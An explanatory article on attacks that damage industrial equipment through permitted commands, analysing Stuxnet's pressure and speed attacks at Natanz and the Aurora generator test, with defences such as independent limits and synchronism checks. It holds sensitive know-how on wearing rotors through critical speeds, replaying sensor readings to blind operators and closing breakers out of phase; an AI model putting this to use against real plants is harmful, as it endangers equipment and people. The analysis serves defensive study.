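# Attacks that damage equipment through permitted control actions

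## What is a within-envelope attack?

A within-envelope attack is a malicious series of commands that damages industrial equipment even though the control system accepts every command. Such attacks are possible because the temperature, vibration, wear and cracking of a pump, turbine or boiler depend on everything it has done so far, while most of its protective limits check one command or one reading at a time. A badly tuned or badly trained controller can send the same damaging commands by accident.

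### The control loop

Nearly all automatic control in industry relies on feedback. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts of a feedback loop. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, and the cycle repeats with the next measurement. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a tank. Engineers decide what level the tank should hold, and the controller keeps adjusting the actuator to return the measured level to that target. Operators normally change only the setpoint, and the controller adjusts the valve.

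The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a stored program and updates its outputs, often many times a second. The program can include on/off logic, timers, counters and PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, the industry's standard correction formula, which computes each correction from the present error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. In a refinery or power station, a distributed control system (DCS) links many such local controllers under a supervisor that sends them setpoints.

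Control loops can also be stacked. A boiler's temperature loop may produce the setpoint for a fuel-flow loop, which positions a valve. A command to the top loop therefore passes through several layers of control before any equipment moves, and a gradual change in the command can become a rapid one at the valve. Krotofil and colleagues add that the setpoints of a large process affect one another, sometimes through feedback paths that nobody designed.

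### Limits and protections

Suppose a control system may run a pump at between 600 and 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and change its speed by at most 50 rpm each second. A request for 1,600 rpm exceeds the static bound, the fixed minimum or maximum on a command. If a request would raise the speed from 700 to 1,400 rpm, the control system applies the rate limit and spreads the change over 14 seconds. In addition to these two limits on commands, plants use safeguards that depend on what the process is doing.

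| Safeguard | What it checks | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Static bound | The value of each command | The control system rejects the command or trims it to the bound |
| Rate limit | The change since the previous command | The control system slows the change down |
| Alarm | A measurement, such as bearing temperature | An operator gets a warning and the process runs on |
| Interlock | Whether a condition holds, such as an open inlet valve | The control system blocks the action until it does |
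| Protective trip | A measurement, against a danger threshold | The machine shuts down |

For the most serious hazards, plants add a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. According to NIST, this system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls does not disable it too.

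In their usual form, these safeguards use little history. A rate limit compares each value with the previous one, and a trip compares the present reading with a fixed number. Many motor relays are an exception. They estimate the heat stored in the windings and block a restart until it has dissipated, but such a relay protects one part against one well-known damage mechanism. A trip also needs a sensor for the harm in question. Most plants measure temperature and pressure continuously but usually have no sensor for a crack growing inside a shaft.

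### Learned controllers

A learned controller is trained on data or in simulation instead of following a control rule written by an engineer. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually on a simulated plant, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards.

In industry, a learned controller typically sits above conventional control. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an arrangement in which proven regulatory controllers keep the process stable while the learned one optimizes for economic goals. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, used a similar arrangement on a small scale, letting a learned controller run the heating of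 an occupied home in Indiana for a month. It adjusted only the thermostat setpoint, and the heat pump's own controls did the rest. It saved about 21% of the heat pump's energy, though the margin of error was wide (2.6 to 38.3%). There were also three complaints of discomfort, which suggests a trade-off between energy savings and comfort.

Full-sized plants have begun to do the same. In October 2025 the automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place. In the company's initial figures, the plant uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power.

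An older installation at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, has run a distillation column for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The learned controller directly controls two valves that operators had been adjusting by hand about every 15 minutes, rather than sitting above a conventional loop. Operators reviewed its recommendations for six months before ENEOS let it act directly. Rule-based limits still constrain it, the old alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off.

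At an oil refinery, a learned controller from the vendor Imubit adjusts the feed and the bed temperatures of a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. It makes these changes every ten minutes "inside the operating envelope set by operations". An article in the refining trade magazine PTQ (*Q3 2025 Issue*, 2025) reports more than 90 refinery applications of such technology.

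These accounts come largely from the companies that sell the systems. The research literature and government advice are more cautious. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a trained controller is fit to deploy, notes that reinforcement learning rarely reaches production where safety is critical. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other US agencies and partners from six more countries. It recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and keeping a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation. ENEOS has such a failsafe, but no human approves each move.

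### The command envelope and the damage envelope

Imubit's phrase about an operating envelope points to the first of two sets that are easy to confuse. The command envelope is the set of commands that the control system accepts. For one setpoint with a static bound and a rate limit, it comes down to a pair of inequalities. Let uₖ be the latest command, uₖ₋₁ the one before it, a and b the bounds, and r the largest permitted step. The control system accepts uₖ if

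a ≤ uₖ ≤ b and |uₖ − uₖ₋₁| ≤ r.

Interlocks add conditions on the present state of the plant. Nothing older than the previous command enters the test.

The damage envelope is the set of operating histories that the equipment survives without lasting harm. Each history consists of a sequence of commands, u₁, u₂, … uₙ, their timing, and the machine's condition at the start, so a single command by itself is neither inside nor outside the envelope.

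For example, suppose a home thermostat accepts any setpoint from 16 to 24 °C and any change of up to one degree, and a child spends the day switching it between 20 and 21. The thermostat accepts every command, but each switch up starts the heat pump's compressor and each switch down stops it, and every start wears the compressor. If the compressor could hypothetically survive 100,000 starts, it would last almost 14 years at an ordinary 20 starts a day, but only 500 days at the child's 200.

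If the same commands arrive with all the 20s in the morning and all the 21s in the afternoon, the compressor runs normally. No static bound or rate limit can block the original order while allowing this one, short of forbidding the one-degree step itself. Heat pump makers commonly solve the problem with a timer that enforces a rest between starts, a limit that depends on the compressor's past operation.

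Control theory has a related pair of ideas, bounds on commands and a "safe set" of plant states. In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) study whether an attacker whose commands stay within known size bounds can still push the plant out of the safe set, for example by taking a vessel above its pressure rating. The damage envelope is broader because it also accounts for a part's history. A part can be at a harmless temperature, pressure and speed and still be a few cycles from cracking. In principle, a variable for "life used so far" could make that history part of the state, but someone would have to estimate it, and a plain limit on commands doesn't include it.

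### The definition and its neighbours

A within-envelope attack is a series of commands that someone sends to do harm, in which every command lies inside the command envelope but the resulting history lies outside the damage envelope.

The definition includes intent because a learned controller that keeps jittering its setpoints could wear out a valve in the same way without anyone attacking it. The command envelope depends on the plant and the day, so the same series of commands may be a within-envelope attack at one site and hit a limit at another. If a trip shuts the machine down before any lasting harm, the machine's history has stayed inside the damage envelope and the attempt has failed.

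The harm can arise by four routes:

- **Resonance:** small pushes repeated at a machine's natural frequency build up into a large vibration.
- **Accumulated wear:** repeated stress, heating or movement uses up the life of a part a little at a time.
- **Badly timed sequences:** harmless actions produce a shock when they come in the wrong order or too close together, as when a valve shuts on a long column of moving water.
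- **Slow drift:** many small changes carry the process to a condition, such as a slightly excessive temperature, that does harm if it lasts.

All of these depend on working controls. The security consultant Ralph Langner points out that cyber-physical attacks in general target the equipment or the process, so an attacker who crashes the control system loses the means of steering that target. But having control may not be enough to do damage. Krotofil and colleagues object to the common claim that an intruder on the control network can do whatever he or she likes, because the physics of the process or its safety equipment may prevent the intended result even if the intruder can send any input.

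Other attacks on equipment call for different defences. The simplest is a command that breaks a limit, such as a speed above the permitted maximum. A correctly enforced static bound stops it. An attacker may instead disable the protection by widening the bound, rewriting the PLC's program or switching off a trip. Better-chosen limits don't prevent this, so operators have to protect the limits themselves, which is one reason to keep the safety system separate.

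Attacks that falsify readings also differ because the controller or operator responds sensibly to false information about the plant. Bulusu (2025) gives an example in *SoK*, a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems. A tone at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope makes it vibrate, without breaking it, and report rotation that is not happening. The flight controller then destabilises the drone by correcting for that rotation.

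Escudero and colleagues call an attack "stealthy" only if it keeps the plant's state within its normal range of operation. They expect stealthy attacks to do smaller but more persistent harm than attacks that ignore detection. A within-envelope attack need not be stealthy in this sense. For example, permitted commands could make a machine vibrate until it breaks, which may be obvious to anyone standing nearby.

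Real cases tend to mix these categories. An intruder might send only permitted speeds, which is within the envelope, and also forge the readings that would have alarmed the operators, which is deception. Krotofil and colleagues divide attacks that damage equipment into those that overstress it, which speeds up wear, and those that violate its safety limits. They put one version of Stuxnet, the malware built to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, in the first group and another in the second. They class the Aurora test, in which US researchers wrecked a generator by remote command, as a violation of safety limits. Classifying a case properly means checking, for each step, whether a correctly enforced limit would have stopped it.

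## Did Stuxnet stay within the limits of the plant?

Stuxnet mostly broke the plant's limits, but one part of the attack used only speeds that the machines pass through at every start and stop. The malware, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, targeted the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran from about 2007 to 2010. One version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) compares the attack code with photographs and film of the plant to work out what each version did and what its makers intended.

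### Why the rotors break easily

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall, thin tube called a rotor. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, and the lighter ones, which contain the useful uranium-235, stay nearer the middle. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants connect many in a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10. The enriched gas (the product) left at one end, and the depleted gas (the tails) left at the other.

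The centrifuges were IR-1s, an old European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. The rotor consists of four aluminium tubes joined by three steel bellows, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). At the normal speed of about 63,000 rpm, the rotor wall moves at about 330 metres per second, nearly the speed of sound in air.

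At that speed the wall is under great stress just from holding itself in a circle. For a thin spinning tube, the stress is

σ = ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the material and v is the speed of the wall. The thickness of the wall doesn't appear in the formula, because a thicker wall is stronger but also has more mass to hold in. Since the stress grows with the square of the speed, a rotor has less room for extra speed than it may seem. Albright and colleagues put the limit for the IR-1 at a wall speed of 440 to 450 metres per second, about a third above normal.

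The gas adds to the load because the rotation throws it against the wall. If there is too much gas, it can also solidify there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that the pressure at the wall is usually 20 to 30 torr (normal air pressure is 760) and that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr. An uneven layer of solid unbalances the rotor, which may then wobble until its bearings fail or it hits the casing.

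A long rotor has critical speeds, at which its rotation resonates with one of its natural bending vibrations and even a slight imbalance makes it shake strongly. The IR-1 runs above several of these speeds, so it has to cross them whenever it starts or stops. Crossing quickly gives the vibration little time to build up, but Langner notes that a rotor can break at any critical speed.

Iran's engineers knew they were running the centrifuges with little margin. Langner thinks they lowered the gas pressure to spare the rotors, even though this reduced output. An official told Albright and colleagues that Iran often ran the centrifuges at about 60,000 rpm for the same reason. Even so, up to 10% of them could break in a year.

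Iran built the plant to keep running while centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves that isolated it from the cascade if it began to shake. Isolating several centrifuges in a stage raised the pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve that opened above a set pressure and released gas into a dump tank. Together, these parts formed the Cascade Protection System.

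### The pressure attack

The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of this protection system. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, showed that this version waited until the cascades were running steadily and then closed valves in six of a module's 18 cascades. In each of the six, it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges, including every one in the two stages at each end. Gas kept flowing in at the feed stage but could no longer leave as product or tails, so the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still open.

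The operators saw none of this on their screens. Before closing the valves, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop. The plant's control program received the same false readings and kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

The exhaust valves should still have released the excess gas. Each was operated by its own small pressure controller, separate from the main controller, but the main controller could change the small controllers' settings over a data link. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the attackers used this link to falsify the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the small controllers registered any pressure as normal.

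McDonald and colleagues call these valves "auxiliary" and say they control the flow into or out of a stage. Langner objects that most of them are relief valves, because control-room footage shows them leading to a separate collecting pipe not used in production. The Institute for Science and International Security also thinks most of them could belong to the dump line, which supports Langner. If Langner is right, the attack disabled a safeguard that would otherwise have counteracted it.

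Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted to cause. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code let the pressure near the feed stage rise until it reached five times its normal value or about two hours had passed, whichever came first. The institute estimates that at five times the normal pressure, the gas at the wall would be at 100 to 150 torr, around the point where it turns solid.

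Langner argues that the attackers could have wrecked the cascades by letting the attack continue. The gas would have solidified and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. The code closely monitored the pressures and the state of the centrifuges, and stopped the attack before this happened. Langner concludes that the attackers aimed to stress the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack.

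This explains why the attack stopped when it did, but stopping so close to solidification left little margin for keeping the rotors intact. The institute calculated that one attack might destroy up to 30 centrifuges, about 18% of a cascade, or in a worse case all 54 of the open ones. The attackers probably accepted some immediate breakage as well as the hidden wear.

This attack belongs mainly among those that deceive or disable safeguards, not among within-envelope attacks. The plant routinely closed isolation valves whenever a centrifuge shook, so each of those commands was acceptable by itself, but feeding gas into a cascade with closed exits was not. Langner explains that true pressure readings at the feed, product and tails pipes would have shut off the feed and set off an alarm. The attack could continue only because it had falsified those readings and taken over the protection system.

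Stuxnet's effect on the rotors was closer to that of a within-envelope attack. If Langner is right, a rotor could still spin normally after the attack but have a shorter remaining life, which would already put its operating history outside the damage envelope.

### The speed attack

The later version, from 2009, attacked the controllers that set the rotor speed. These controllers acted through frequency converters, or drives, which supply each motor with alternating current at the frequency that matches the requested speed. Stuxnet alternated between two kinds of run, about a month apart. In the overspeed run, it commanded an increase from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes, including the acceleration. In the slowdown run, it commanded the rotors to slow to 120 rpm and then return to normal speed, which took about 50 minutes by Langner's account.

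At 84,600 rpm, a rotor spins about a third faster than normal, which raises the stress in its wall by 80% according to the formula above. The wall would be moving at 443 metres per second, within the range where Albright and colleagues expect the rotor to fly apart. But they calculated that the rotors may never have gone that fast. For most of the run, the drives accelerated the rotors by only about 21 rpm each second, which would have brought them to between 79,000 and 83,000 rpm after 15 minutes, depending on their starting speed. Resonance could still have broken them at those speeds.

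Langner also doubts that the overspeed run broke most rotors on the first attempt. The attackers had planned a different run for the following month, which suggests they expected many centrifuges to still be working.

The drives accepted Stuxnet's order to overspeed to 84,600 rpm, but that doesn't put the order inside the plant's command envelope. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that the code waited until the drives had been running for days between 807 and 1,210 hertz, or roughly 48,000 to 73,000 rpm. The attackers evidently considered this the normal range, and the speed they ordered is far above it.

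Symantec also found that Stuxnet set the drives' speed by rewriting their maximum and running them at 100% of the new value. It appears to have switched off many of the drives' warnings and protective functions too. The overspeed run was therefore an ordinary violation of a safe limit, possible because the controller could change that limit. The motors did not prevent overspeed either, since Langner says they could turn at up to 100,000 rpm, far faster than the rotors could withstand.

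The slowdown run comes closest to an attack within the plant's limits. A centrifuge passes through every speed between 120 and 63,000 rpm whenever it starts or stops, and Langner expects that the drives slowed the rotors smoothly, as in a normal shutdown. The danger came from taking working machines down and back up through their critical speeds when there was no reason to stop them. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, add that a rotor can become unbalanced if it slows with gas still inside, which is why plants empty centrifuges quickly when something goes wrong.

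Later events at Natanz also suggest that a loss of speed can be dangerous. After an explosion and blackout there in April 2021, The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) raised that possibility in its headline. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* judged that the loss of power in June 2025 had probably damaged centrifuges in the underground halls. These events are weaker evidence about Stuxnet because a power cut leaves the rotors uncontrolled, while the drives Stuxnet manipulated kept regulating the speed.

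How far Stuxnet slowed the rotors is also uncertain. Langner describes them as almost stopping, but Albright and colleagues think they may have slowed too gradually for that, losing less than 12,000 rpm before the run ended. In that case the rotors may have missed some or all of the critical speeds. The part of Stuxnet that best fits the definition may therefore have done no lasting harm, which would make it only an attempt to damage equipment.

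During both kinds of run, the attackers left the Cascade Protection System working, although they already had the code to disable it, so a centrifuge that cracked would still have triggered its isolation valves. Langner takes this as further evidence that they didn't want mass destruction. Albright and Stricker leave open whether independent safety systems also saved some of the machines.

Many accounts, including Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), say that Stuxnet also replayed recorded readings during the speed attack. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his analysis, the speed attack simply suspended the plant's control program, which left the last normal speeds in the controller's memory, where any monitoring screen would have read them. Symantec, however, describes a playback of earlier speeds to the monitoring software.

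In both versions, the screens would have shown a normal speed. According to Langner, a person in the hall without ear protection could have heard the change, because at least 164 centrifuges would have slowed down and sped up together. Their sound was a crude measure of their speed that didn't pass through the infected controller.

### How many centrifuges broke?

The usual estimate is that Natanz lost about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from Albright and colleagues, who studied the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects Iran's nuclear sites. Natanz had 8,692 IR-1 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, which implied that those had broken.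 Even if 10% broke each year, a plant of this size would lose only about 220 in three months, so something unusual had probably happened.

It is harder to show that Stuxnet was the cause. The attack code contained a normal frequency of 1,064 hertz, the same figure a government official had given for the IR-1 in 2008. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. These facts are good evidence that Stuxnet was aimed at Natanz and had some effect there, but they don't establish how many machines it broke.

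Albright and colleagues considered other explanations, including badly made or assembled centrifuges in the affected module. They couldn't confirm that the plant used the types of drive that the code checked for. The number of cascades enriching uranium in the module also fell over several months, from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November. A neighbouring module showed no such drop, although Iran may have replaced broken machines there too quickly for the inspectors' figures to show the losses.

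Langner writes that the "actual outcome" is unclear, because outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. The plant's production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when the module suffered its worst losses.

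In a February 2011 update, Albright and colleagues called the effect significant. The newspaper Dawn quotes their view that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but hadn't delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Another passage, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, suggests that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyber attack than people often believe. Later writers have tended to leave out these doubts. Aanonsen, for instance, cites the 2010 study for an estimate that Stuxnet destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges, but the study gave that number in a question and described its assessment as preliminary.

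The evidence for the pressure attack is even weaker. The institute found that up to 20% of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's early phase, close to the 18% it had calculated for one attack, but inexperienced operators could have caused the same losses. A sharp drop in output per centrifuge in late 2008 and early 2009 is another possible sign of the attack.

Modest losses don't necessarily mean Stuxnet failed. Langner thinks its makers wanted to wear the centrifuges down and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock, so destroying all the working ones would not have stopped Iran for long. The institute, however, infers from the switch to the speed attack that the attackers wanted to break more centrifuges than the pressure attack could. We can't tell which view is right from the number of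 broken centrifuges, because a deliberately restrained attack and a partly unsuccessful one could produce the same losses.

### What would a fixed speed bound have stopped?

If a separate device had limited every rotor to 66,000 rpm, about 5% above normal, and the infected controller had been unable to change that limit, the stress in the rotor wall would have risen by 10% instead of approaching the breaking point. The overspeed run, starting from 63,000 rpm, would have reached the limit in less than two and a half minutes. With a limit of 72,600 rpm, the top of the range that the attackers treated as normal, the stress would still have risen by a third.

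The device would also need to hold the speed at the bound rather than shut the machine down, because a shutdown takes the rotor through its critical speeds, which could cause a different kind of damage.

A rate limit would have added little protection. In the overspeed run, the rotor sped up by 21 rpm each second. At that rate, it would take about 50 minutes to go from rest to its normal speed, so any rate limit that allowed a faster start would also have allowed this acceleration.

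It is hard to keep a limit out of an attacker's reach. Natanz already had limits in devices separate from the main controllers, namely the drives and the pressure controllers of the exhaust valves. Stuxnet got past them because the main controllers could rewrite their settings. A limit is independent only if a compromised controller can't change it, for example because a technician has to change it at the device.

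Even such a bound would have missed the slowdown run, in which the rotors never exceeded their normal speed. A minimum speed would not work either, because operators must be able to stop a centrifuge, especially when something goes wrong. A more useful rule might allow a slowdown only after the gas has been emptied, or limit how many times a month a rotor may cross its critical speeds. Neither rule can be written as a fixed bound on speed.

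The speed bound would not have affected the pressure attack, which didn't need to change the speed. A mechanical relief valve, set to open at a fixed pressure regardless of the controller's commands, could have kept the gas from reaching the pressure at which it turns solid. But it would still have allowed pressure rises below its threshold. If Langner is right that the attackers wanted rotors to fail early, repeated rises like these might also have worked, but more slowly.

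## What did the Aurora generator test show?

The Aurora test showed that an intruder can wreck a generator using only commands to open and close a circuit breaker, the switch that connects the generator to the grid. The damage came from closing the breaker when the generator had fallen out of step with the grid. Stuxnet's overspeed run broke a limit that could be written as a number, but a breaker has only two positions, so there is no range of values for a static bound or a rate limit to restrict.

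The US Department of Homeland Security ran the test at Idaho National Laboratory in March 2007. According to MuckRock's *Aurora*, which draws on documents the department later released, the test took almost a year to plan and a few minutes to carry out. The target was a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. Acting as attackers, the researchers took over the protective relay, a device that monitors the electricity supply and operates the breaker. They switched off one of the relay's safeguards, then repeatedly opened the breaker, let the generator drift out of step and closed the breaker again.

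In *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, Zeller (2011) of Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, a maker of protective relays, describes the video of the test. The machine jolts visibly, and small pieces fly off the coupling between the engine and the generator. After more than a dozen closings, white smoke from the coupling fills the room. Instruments reportedly recorded torques of up to five times normal. The test damaged the generator and left the engine fit only for scrap. MuckRock writes that the machine blew up, which seems to be an overstatement. The surrounding grid showed no noticeable effect.

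### Why a generator has to be in step

The rotor of a generator is a spinning magnet. When the generator is connected to the grid, currents in the stationary part around the rotor (the stator) produce a rotating magnetic field, and the rotor turns in step with that field, which is called synchronism. Before connecting a generator, an operator or an automatic synchroniser has to match its voltage, frequency and phase to the grid's. Phase is the position in the alternating cycle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. If the phases differ by 180 degrees, one voltage peaks when the other is at its lowest point.

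Suppose both voltages have the same size V but differ in phase by an angle δ. The voltage across the open breaker is then

ΔV = 2V sin(δ/2).

This voltage is about 17% of V at 10 degrees, the largest difference the usual standards allow, and twice V at 180 degrees. When the breaker closes, the voltage drives a current limited only by the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) of the generator, its transformer and the grid. IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a guide from a committee of relay engineers, gives an example in which closing at 180 degrees produces six times the rated current. A short circuit at the same generator's terminals, which the generator must be built to withstand, would produce five times the rated current.

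The current creates a magnetic torque that pulls the rotor towards the grid's phase. The grid usually has far more inertia than any one generator, so most of the adjustment happens in the generator. Its rotor speeds up or slows down abruptly, while the inertia of the engine or turbine at the other end of the shaft resists the change, and the shaft twists. The jolt can also set off a natural twisting vibration of the shaft, called a torsional mode, which adds further cycles of stress.

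### Ordinary commands in a harmful order

Operators routinely open breakers to take equipment out of service and close them to bring it back. Many breakers on power lines also open automatically after a lightning strike and then reclose, because the fault has often cleared by then.

When a breaker disconnects a generator from the grid, the engine keeps driving it but the grid no longer takes its power, so it speeds up until its speed controller reduces the fuel. Closing the breaker is harmless if the generator is still in step with the grid or someone has synchronised it again, but the same command can cause a violent jolt if the generator is out of step. How quickly it drifts out of step depends on its inertia and how much power it was sending out. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research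 institute, notes that the generator may hardly drift if its output matches the load still connected to it.

Ordinary generator protection is poorly suited to this problem because engineers designed much of it for short circuits and faults inside the machine. There is no excess current while the breaker is open, so an overcurrent relay can react only after the breaker closes, which is what causes the damage. Zeller (2010), in *Myth or Reality*, reviewed the usual protective functions and concluded that most would operate too late or not at all.

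A frequency relay can detect a generator speeding up but may respond too late. Relays filter their measurements so that one bad reading does not cause a shutdown, and engineers add delays so that generators stay connected through brief disturbances. If relays were much more sensitive, generators could disconnect at every swing in frequency, and a small disturbance could become a large one. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, requires frequency and voltage relays to be set to support the grid's stability.

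The safeguard against this is the synchronism check, a relay function that compares the voltages on the two sides of a breaker and blocks closing unless they match. The Idaho generator had one, but the researchers disabled it as part of the simulated attack. By the definition used here, the test was not a within-envelope attack, because the intact control system would have blocked the damaging commands. IEEE PSRC likewise writes that an Aurora attacker has to bypass or disable the normal synchronising logic.

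This holds only for breakers that have such a check. Any breaker that can separate a generator from the grid can also reconnect it out of step, even one in an unstaffed substation miles away. EPRI calculated that the breaker's location does not affect the torque if the impedance between the generator and the grid is the same. A check at the generator's own breaker does not help, because that breaker stays closed and the voltages on its two sides stay equal. If the distant breaker has no check of its own, the control system may accept every command, and the same sequence would fully qualify as a within-envelope attack.

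### How much damage does one closing do?

EPRI grades the effects of sudden torque using an IEEE standard for large generators. A switching event that changes the torque by up to half the generator's rating uses up a negligible part of its life. Larger changes, up to the torque of a short circuit at the terminals, may shorten the generator's life even though it is designed to survive them. The most severe out-of-step closings could require rewinding the stator, or repairing or replacing the rotor.

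These grades are only a rough guide. EPRI calls the relation between torque and damage "a very complex question", partly because a shaft accumulates fatigue (cracking caused by repeated stress) from every earlier fault and switching event. The same closing could therefore do more harm to an old shaft than to a new one.

The risk of damage also depends on the generator's connection to the grid, because a transformer or a long line adds impedance, which limits the current. EPRI calculated that if the impedance outside the generator is more than about 1.6 times the generator's own, even the worst out-of-step closing produces less torque than a short circuit at the terminals. A generator connected this way should survive one such closing, though it may shorten the generator's life. What happened in Idaho would therefore not necessarily happen on every network.

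For large machines, the best evidence comes from accidents. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, by Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, describes one involving a Canadian hydroelectric generator in December 2021. The generator was rated at 526 megavolt-amperes (MVA), more than 200 times the size of the Idaho machine, and was returning to service after work on its transformer and controls. An installer had wired a small measuring transformer backwards, which inverted the voltage signal used for synchronising. The automatic synchroniser, the dial that operators use to synchronise by hand and the synchronism check all depended on this signal, so all three indicated a perfect match when the generator was exactly half a cycle out of phase with the grid.

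The crew first connected the generator with the automatic synchroniser. They noticed a disturbance and suspected a bad closing angle, but did not consider that the generator might have been fully out of phase. Four days later they synchronised by hand, hoping for a smoother connection, and closed the breaker at exactly 180 degrees. Nagpal and colleagues used recordings of this second event to calculate a torque of about four times the generator's rating. Several protective functions registered the disturbance, but none shut the machine down. BC Hydro had used a dedicated scheme for detecting out-of-phase closings for at least 20 years, but had not fitted it to this breaker. The crew discovered the error only when they examined the recordings.

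Inspections found no damage that engineers could attribute to the two closings, although nobody could quantify how much life the generator had lost. In December 2020, an out-of-phase closing damaged the rotor of an 800 MVA steam turbine generator and put the machine out of service for 98 days, at a total cost of about $16 million. IEEE PSRC also describes a transformer that developed a fault after one closing at 180 degrees and was destroyed after a second.

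A generator far larger than the one in Idaho can come through two severe closings apparently unharmed, while another can need months of repair. We can't estimate from these cases how often damage occurs, because a closing that breaks nothing may go unnoticed, as the first one at BC Hydro nearly did. IEEE PSRC says damaging events are becoming more common in the reports it receives, but that could partly reflect better detection. An attacker might also cause more damage than an accident does, because a crew stops when it finds the fault and an attacker may keep going.

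### The defences and their limits

EPRI reviewed two strategies. One is to stop a breaker from closing out of step. The other is to detect that a generator has been cut off and open its own breaker before anyone can reconnect it.

| Defence | What it depends on | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronism check on every tie breaker | Voltage, frequency and phase on both sides of the breaker | It needs correct measurements, and someone inside the substation could wire around it |
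| Delay before reclosing | How long the breaker has been open | It slows restoration, and has to cover every parallel breaker |
| Lockout after a trip | Whether someone has reset the breaker since it opened | It interferes with automatic reclosing and remote control |
| Dedicated relay at the generator | Changes in the generator's frequency and its estimated phase | It may miss a separation or shut the generator down unnecessarily |

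Each of these defences makes the effect of a command depend on the state of the equipment. The synchronism check measures whether the generator and the grid match at that moment. The delay and the lockout depend on the breaker's recent history. They give the generator's own protection time to disconnect it before the breaker closes again, so the closing can't jolt it. The dedicated relay disconnects the generator and does not act on the distant breaker.

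EPRI considers the synchronism check the most effective of these, provided it quickly blocks the breaker from closing once the generator starts to drift. Zeller recommends extending the check to every breaker that could join two sections of the grid and to every source of closing commands, including manual switches.

The attacker must also be unable to disable or alter the check. In Idaho the researchers could turn it off because they controlled the relay that contained it, much as Stuxnet could rewrite the limits in the centrifuge drives. Zeller recommends a second relay that supervises the first and has no communications connection. For lockouts, EPRI favours electromechanical devices, which an intruder cannot reprogram over a network. Discussing the BC Hydro case, Nagpal and colleagues recommend separate measuring transformers for the synchroniser and the check, so that one wiring error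 cannot give both false readings.

The drawback of delayed reclosing may be modest. In an older paper on reclosing, GE reports that some utilities had lengthened their delays to protect turbine shafts and had seen no loss of reliability. Others still wanted fast reclosing, because losing several lines at once can make the grid unstable.

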